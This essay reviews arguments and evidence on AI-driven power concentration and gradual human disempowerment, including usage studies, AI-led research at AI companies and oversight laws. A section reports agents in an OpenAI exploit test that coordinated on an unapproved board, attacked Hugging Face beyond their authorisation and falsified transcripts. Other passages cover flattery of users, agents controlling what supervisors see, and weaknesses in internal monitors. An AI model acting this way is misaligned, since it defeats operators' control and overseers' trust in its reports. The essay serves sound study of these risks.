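But Anthropic was not trying to take power, and it had no superintelligence. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to doubt that governments will keep their advantage. As AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, people will need AI to defend against them, and eventually every country's armed forces will depend on it completely. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so none of them is indispensable. If AI began to improve itself rapidly and one company pulled far ahead, a government's means of stopping that company might run on the company's own models. The US armed forces used Claude in the Iran war while the government was trying to get rid of it, which is a mild early example of such dependence.

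There are no past cases to check the 23% against. The author says that the ranges are wide and that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, which is itself based on more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can help a forecaster notice what they have missed, but it also compounds errors. Few people can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance by instinct, yet the difference has a large effect over several steps. If a route needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the route has a 6% chance. With 60% for each step the total is 13%, and with 40% it is under 3%.

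The figure is also conditional on the two assumptions, so someone who gives them together a 50% chance of being true would get only about 12% from this scenario. Because the author assumes that AI systems do what their controllers intend, the estimate leaves out futures in which no human is in control. It measures an extreme form of concentration and can't be used to judge how likely diffusion is.

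The comparison between routes seems more useful than the total, although it rests on the same guesses. The 8% for company leaders apparently leaves out the partnership between a company and an elected leader, which is one of the two largest routes. In a partnership, nobody has to overpower the government, because it is taking part. A developer that can refuse a president makes this route harder, so a government power to punish refusal makes it easier, even if the government wants that power only to buy software on its own terms.

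## The gradual disempowerment argument and records of how people use AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case that power could diffuse until nobody is in control. It describes companies, governments and individuals replacing people with AI because it works better or costs less, until people have little influence left over the economy, culture or the state. Forecasts of coups and takeovers assume that somebody ends up in control, but in this scenario no AI system seizes power and no group of people plots to take it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and might even end in human extinction, because people might no longer be able to secure the land, energy and food they need.

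### Why institutions have needed people

Economies, states and cultures have done terrible things to people, but on the whole they serve human interests fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems have always needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

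In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does the work instead, workers earn and spend less, so businesses have less reason to make what those workers want.

States depend on people for taxes and obedience. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, as in the argument from many hands, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI systems could do much of this work, and they might write laws too complex for citizens to understand without AI help.

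Culture has depended on people in a less obvious way, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful it can become. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to one another would not have that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became part of later models' training data, and other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

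Competition pushes firms and countries to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human officers in charge of its defences may fear a rival that doesn't. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for workers that don't apply to software. Expecting automation also makes it more likely, because students and firms that think AI will soon do a job stop investing in the skills for it, and then they need AI to do it.

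Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How a tax on AI could weaken citizens

One loop in the argument begins with the sensible policy of taxing AI companies and sharing the money. In an invented example, a government collects 80% of its revenue from wages and from what workers buy. New schools would cost it 10 billion and add 40 billion to people's future earnings. At a tax rate of 30%, it would get 12 billion back, so it would have a financial reason to build them even if it didn't care about children.

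1. AI takes over most of the work. The same schools now add only 4 billion to earnings and return 1.2 billion in tax. The government can still build them, but at a net cost of 8.8 billion, so it has to want them for their own sake.
2. Taxes on AI profits grow to 90% of revenue. A strike by half the workforce would once have cost the government about 40% of its income. Now it costs 5%.
3. The government can't afford to lose the AI companies, so it listens when they ask for fewer limits on automation.
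4. People without wages live on government payments. The state used to need its citizens' money, and now they need the state's. AI surveillance and policing also make protest easier to prevent.
5. With less to gain from its citizens and less to fear, the government neglects schools and consultation. People become less able to do work that AI can't, and the loop returns to the first step.

Kulveit and colleagues call the fourth step a shifted burden. The state rescues people from a failing economy, but this makes them depend more on the state just as it loses reasons to serve them. Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country that relies on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its taxpayers. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education before the countries became democracies.

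This evidence supports the direction of the loop better than its strength. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it had oil. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments court them because they vote. So votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But retired people live alongside workers and soldiers whom the state does need, and nobody knows whether elections would still protect people if the state needed no one. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and named rentier states as one of the few topics on which the paper supplied them.

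Citizens could lose some influence long before AI does most of the work. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of a public consultation that checks everyone's identity so that no one can submit fake letters. Officials used to take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew and cared about the subject. When everyone can have AI write one, officials can no longer tell who feels strongly, even though every letter comes from a real person.

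### Living on shares or taxes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a partly sympathetic critic, accepts that people may stop earning wages but disputes that they would lose economic power. It argues that people own the AI systems, so the income that went to workers would go to those owners. AI systems would keep money of their own only if the law allowed it. Even then, competition between unlimited copies might hold their pay close to the cost of running them, and people could tax that pay at more than 50%.

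Defenders of the thesis reply that it is hard to own a share of everything. An index fund mostly holds established companies, but in an upheaval much of the growth goes to new ones. When the defenders wrote, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

Shares and taxes also depend on a state that enforces property rights and pays out what it collects. The critic objects that this is already true. But someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, while a person living entirely on dividends or a state payment has nothing to fall back on.

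The objection weakens the claim that people as a whole must become poor. It is much less reassuring for anyone without shares, and the critic expects economic power to become very concentrated. If the state then redistributes the money through taxes, the outcome depends on the loop above.

### What happened to the landowners

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, ran the political system, and could have made the huge investments that industry needed. Yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence.

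Part of the explanation is that factories and railways earned far higher returns than land. Suppose a landowner starts with wealth of 100 that grows by 2% a year, and an industrialist starts with 1 that grows by 10%. After 61 years the industrialist is richer, although the landowner's wealth has more than tripled. The landowner could have bought into industry, but nobody knew in advance which businesses would succeed, and the profits from a good factory could pay for the next one without outside investors.

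Millidge adds that owners capture all the gains from a new economy only if they can charge each user of their capital the most that user would pay. In a fast-changing economy, owners don't know how much that is, so some of the gain goes to whoever runs the new businesses, which this time could be AI systems.

Several readers of the essay drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that losing relative power was no disaster for European nobles because their heirs are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their wealth. Revolutions and land reform ruined many of the rest. Nobles made up roughly 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and few of their descendants live on rent from land.

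The comparison may also be too comforting because aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food and housing and could employ the aristocrats' grandchildren. An economy that AI systems ran for one another might have no use for people's grandchildren. One reader argued that even this need not be bad, because AI systems might deserve a share of the future, as children do. That argument depends on whether AI systems matter morally, which we can't learn from the history of landowners.

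### Is any of this new?

In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim objected that "disempowerment" implies that people now have control to lose. He argued that a majority of citizens in a democracy couldn't reliably get a company to shut down a data centre, even if they wanted to. He added that companies already ignore laws and power is already in few hands, and he thought AI had little to do with either.

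David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, largely accepted that the process it describes continues older trends in how technology turns money into influence. He said his co-author David Duvenaud would instead stress that things change once people become redundant. Another reader thought Manheim had understated voters' power, since a large enough majority in Congress can pass a law.

Duvenaud's side has the better case on labour's share of income, the central measure in "Gradual Disempowerment". That share has stayed near 60% in the United States through electrification and computers, so those technologies did not make workers unnecessary, though they may have changed the distribution of power in other ways. But the steady share also shows that the feedback loop the paper describes had barely begun by the time of writing.

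*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might have time to stop the process if it is slow, and favors leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process would damage people's means of correcting it, since companies that profit from automation would use their money to influence the governments meant to restrain them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt it, if voters acted while governments still depended on them.

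### Does an owner who must compete still decide?

The critic with the hardest objection accepts nearly everything up to this point, but argues that power would become concentrated because the heads of the leading states and AI companies would keep their influence even if ordinary people lost theirs. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, a president can ask one whether the current course leads to disaster and get an honest answer. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to change course, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes bargains easier to keep. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

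Defenders of the thesis reply that people at the top often serve their institutions more than they direct them. Britain's tax office is formally the king's, but he doesn't decide what it collects. A government's AI systems would likewise serve the government, and a president who wanted them to be personally loyal would be trying to turn a republic into a dictatorship. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI both fought their parliaments and were executed, which is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual loss.

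The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Defenders think an AI system can do what its developer wants, and settle conflicts tolerably well, while society as a whole still drifts away from what people want. The critic would worry much less about that drift if AI were even this well aligned. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* couldn't tell whether the paper's concern is that some people might not get a faithful AI representative or that having one might not be enough.

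This rests on a disagreement about what counts as deciding. If the chief executive of one of 20 companies that AI largely runs insisted on approving every major decision herself, the company would slow down, rivals would take its customers and the board would replace her with somebody who trusts the AI. She has the authority to decide, but she can keep her job only by deferring to the AI.

As with the loan officers' votes, an executive controls a decision to the extent that the outcome would change if she wanted something different. If any successor would have to do the same, her wishes make almost no difference, and nobody has gained the power she lost. But a founder who controls the company's shares and can accept lower profits still decides something.

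If all 20 executives kept people in charge, none would fall behind the others, but an executive who did so alone would. The two firms that shared a hiring algorithm were in the same position. So the critic's case depends on the owners being able to agree and check that everyone keeps the agreement. A handful of companies in one country could probably manage that, or their government could require it. Rival states with secret military programmes would find it much harder.

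The critic also tries to build a version of the thesis that works, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, competition and imperfect alignment together cause the harm. There are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve people, and the people who give them the most control get ahead. People then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI systems should pursue their own aims. Those who disagree use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

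Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies but say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan. They propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own and faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to delay disempowerment at best, because whoever evades a limit can earn the profit that others give up, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. They also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, although a state's dependence on such taxes starts the loop. The effect of these taxes would depend heavily on whether people received the money as a right they could defend in court or as a payment the government could stop.

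The critic thinks some of these remedies address the wrong problem. People are often selfish or incompetent, and AI that shared their goals might carry out their wishes better than they could. On this view, handing over a decision can increase a person's control over the result. Kulveit and colleagues agree that some uses of AI strengthen people, and list distinguishing these from harmful uses as an open research problem.

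### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers have begun to measure how people hand decisions to AI, but so far mostly at the level of individuals. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind today's models.

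The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A chat rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the person. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was barely an issue, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

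For actions, a mild case is a user who asks whether to send a message now but keeps the final say. In a moderate case the user regularly asks what to do about significant but separate matters, and in a severe case they hand over many decisions across different parts of their life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
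| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then said "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of regretted actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something don't always tell the chatbot.

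These users asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the right, and usually accepted the answer. Claude rarely pushed them into anything. When a user's beliefs became distorted, the user typically proposed a theory, Claude agreed too eagerly, and the user built on it.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Part of the rise came from more conversations on personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers can't say why, but the increase roughly coincided with the release of new models. Different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. As models make fewer basic mistakes,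 complaints about those mistakes also take up less of the sample, which leaves a larger share for other conversations.

Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people keep the economy serving their interests. Here, consumers' choices would reward the behaviour that weakens them, much as users' clicks helped reward flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

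A further experiment gives some reassurance. The researchers took 360 prompts that invite Claude to take over a decision, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the best. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The scoring model therefore did not favor such answers, as users apparently did, but it did not correct for that preference either.

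### How often people check their agents

Conversations about relationships provide little evidence about agents that act on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that other businesses have built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval.

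| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. A beginner can refuse a proposed action when asked, whereas someone who has turned on automatic approval can object only by interrupting. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't prove that people object more often overall. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

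Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests, and other accounts put the figure slightly higher. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are approving requests without checking them, because that depends on how many of the requests are bad. Someone who approves 93% could be catching every mistake if 2% of proposed actions are mistakes, but would miss at least 13 out of every 20 mistakes if 20% are. A better test would be to insert known mistakes and count how many of them users stop, or to vary the agent's advice at random, as in the trial with the data specialists.

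People supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among agents built by businesses other than Anthropic, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Inside Anthropic, people stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have been right to step in less. Only 0.8% of actions by the other businesses' agents appeared irreversible, though a single bad irreversible action can still do serious damage.

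On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops it made on its own, it offered the user a choice between several approaches. The user chooses, but Claude controls the agenda because it decides which approaches to list. A beginner probably won't notice if it leaves one out, though an experienced programmer may.

Programmers made nearly all of these choices themselves before these tools, and now share them with the agent. They can turn off automatic approval at any time, which is easy while they still understand the code but harder once they have let an agent write most of it. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

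### From individual users to a society

Both usage studies come from Anthropic and rely on its models to classify what people did. For privacy reasons, Anthropic employees couldn't read most of the conversations. The Claude.ai study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't track whether a person's reliance grew over months. OpenAI's or Google's users may behave differently.

More fundamentally, *Who's in Charge?* measures a different kind of disempowerment from the one in the thesis. It does not count lost skills or deference as disempowerment in themselves, so someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered by its definition. If officials at a ministry let Claude draft every regulation and were happy with the results, their conversations might all be rated "none", yet this is the kind of handover that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Conversely,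 a man who lets Claude write his love letters may lose something important to him without any change in how his town is governed. The study says that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the individual kind.

It does suggest a link between the two. Before AI agents compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win, and their work reflects the AI's values more than the people's, important work will drift away from what people want. But the rates by subject give this only modest support, because moderate or severe disempowerment potential was rarest where most of the paid work was. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, while Anthropic's charts show about 3% for law and government, 1% for business and finance, and close to zero for software.

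The logs also don't show what people did before they used AI. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked a friend, a priest or an astrologer, and may never have made such decisions alone. The change would be that millions of people now ask the same adviser, which can't be detected by rating each conversation separately.

Experiments by other researchers come closer to that. They used volunteers and set tasks, but they compared people who had a particular kind of AI help with people who didn't, which isn't possible with the logs. *Who's in Charge?* cites Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that writing with the help of an opinionated model changed the opinions people expressed. Two other studies it cites, by Padmakumar and He and by Anderson and colleagues (both 2024), found that writing or developing ideas with AI can make different people's work more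 alike. It also cites two randomised trials from 2025, by groups under Luettgau and Kirk, in which sustained use of AI brought no clear long-term benefit to well-being. According to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, people readily follow an AI's personal advice.

Kulveit and colleagues would track the larger process through AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. Anthropic's logs contain none of this, but governments could collect some of it. A finance ministry could start with the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies' profits, since the tax loop would show up there first.

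## AI companies that hand their own research to AI agents

AI companies have begun to publish figures of this kind about their own work. Developing a new model involves thousands of choices about what to train it on, which experiments to run and what to test before release. A few developers make those choices for everyone who will use the model. If they delegate the choices to agents, power could gather in a few companies and then leave human hands, combining both forms of collective disempowerment.

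### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records, so the percentages are probably rough.

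Claude also writes more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Decoder reports that in March the median guess among 130 employees was a fourfold gain, and that Anthropic thinks the actual gain is a bit lower.

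Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how much research output rises with eight times as much code. In one textbook formula, code and all other work matter equally, and if only the code increases, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In every standard model Kwa tried, output more than doubles, provided the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's.

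People see little of this work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Fifty may be enough if the monitors find the cases that matter, but software then chooses which of the agents' decisions people see, which is a form of agenda control.

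### Two years of progress in one

The best outside evidence on what this delegation achieves is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined staff surveys, data on computing power and internal test scores (including those of unreleased models), and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

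Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

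METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the original pace without AI. But staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents doing research by themselves. A faster pace also doesn't show who chose the direction of the research.

Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled. They may be overstating their productivity, as programmers in earlier METR research did, or much of the extra work may not improve the models.

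Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster (his full reply is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions also let Anthropic decide how much the public learns about it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it can do this sort of study only if they give it access.

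### A threshold that Anthropic wrote and judges

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing risks as its models improve, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says isn't close. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in its rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

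On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest released model didn't appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future pace.

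Acting on an expectation makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted to investors that it had noticed a previous acceleration only after it happened. But it hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision, so nobody outside the company can judge them.

METR could at least dispute the observed figures. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than twofold. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's own numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed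 it.

Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has met it. Once the threshold is met, the company has to take only the steps it set for itself. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

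A small group holds that power within Anthropic. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. All seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of testing, in which founders and employees unite to neutralise the trust. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that hurt the share price would cost them a great deal.

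Anthropic also warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, to the point where no group of people could easily understand or control them. The founders would then have formal control of research that nobody at the company could follow. Power would look concentrated to an outsider checking who owns the shares, but it might look diffuse to an engineer trying to explain the research results.

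### People still make the most important contributions

AI research doesn't seem to be fully automated yet. At level 5 of the automation scale, as Mint describes it, an AI system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved. Anthropic found no part of its research where Claude does this, and even where Claude leads, a person supervises.

Those figures are for August, and Anthropic has since finished training newer models that it hadn't released by early November. But METR saw data on those models and reached a similar view. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

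People who supervise research agents may not fully control the research, because they may see only what the agents report. If a manager has ten agents try ten ideas and reads only their summaries, she may fund the idea with the most exaggerated summary. She still makes the decision, but she bases it on information that the agents selected and exaggerated.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI keeps speeding up research while people stay in control of it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) But by Anthropic's figures, Claude Code could solve under 20% of open-ended problems in September 2025 and 76% in May 2026, so people may not stay in control for long. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field.

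### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone began to cooperate and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, an AI safety organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another such organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what had happened.

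*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI chose for the investigation. About 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

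OpenAI first reported that the agents aimed to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to score well, and nothing in this account indicates that they sought power.

OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack the programs in the test, but not to talk to one another, attack another company or tamper with the records of what they did. No manager or user chose the target or asked for it. For several days, hundreds of agents decided among themselves what to do with OpenAI's computers. This is diffusion on a small scale, even if nobody had meant to hand over the decision.

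OpenAI regained control. It disclosed the break-in, shut down the main model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. The company could still switch its agents off, so the incident looks more like a corrected failure than a lasting loss of power. The incident is less reassuring about detection, because the attack went on for days and agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. There was also too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse it, including one that had played a minor part in the incident.

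A later test supports this concern. METR reported in October that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all evaluations of its most capable models.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's and that METR has documented dozens more across the major developers. METR wants companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Anthropic has warned investors that agents may "pursue objectives collectively in ways not intended or endorsed by any user", as quoted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic Sets IPO Range Valuing Company At Up To $1.4 Trillion*.

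### Models that stay inside the company

The public can't use the models that speed up Anthropic's research the most. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A company may have good reasons to hold a model back, such as further safety tests. But if it permanently kept its best models to itself, only a small group could use the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues describe this as one route to a coup. Outside users also couldn't notice faults in the models, as ChatGPT's users did when GPT-4o began to flatter them.

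Employees who object to a project can act as a check on their managers because the company needs their work. Each task that an agent takes over weakens that check a little. If 50 researchers had refused to train a model in 2024, the project might have stopped, but once agents can do most of that work, managers might carry on without them.

### What outsiders can see and stop

Three American states have passed laws that cover large developers, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Dario Amodei proposed going further with a law for the leading laboratories. These measures differ in whether they give anyone else a say:

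| Measure | What it requires | Who decides about the research |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
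| Amodei's risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside laboratories | Access for people who don't work for the company | The developer |
| Amodei's blocking power | Government permission to stop risky training | The developer and the government |
| Amodei's waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The developer, after a delay |

The state laws make companies' decisions visible but don't change who makes them. That visibility can still matter, since whistleblowers, journalists and courts need information to act on. Unlike METR's study, the Illinois audits don't depend on a company's invitation. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public.

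Only the blocking power gives anyone besides the developer a veto. In the RAND model's terms, the minimal coalition needed for a risky training run would grow from the developer alone to the developer and the government. But the same government tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers over a contract term, and it could use a veto over training for similar ends.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit for compulsory tests and assessments, which a company worth over $1 trillion can afford more easily than a new rival. It applies less well to the waiting period, because the developer with the strongest model would have to stop first while the others caught up.

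Amodei opposes a general pause, and Anthropic won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its models. Using METR's figures, if Anthropic worked at a relative speed of 1.2 without AI's help and a rival worked at 2, Anthropic would need 20 months to match a year of the rival's progress. Anthropic could take the work back from its agents tomorrow, but one of the engineers it would have to rely on hadn't written any code for five months.
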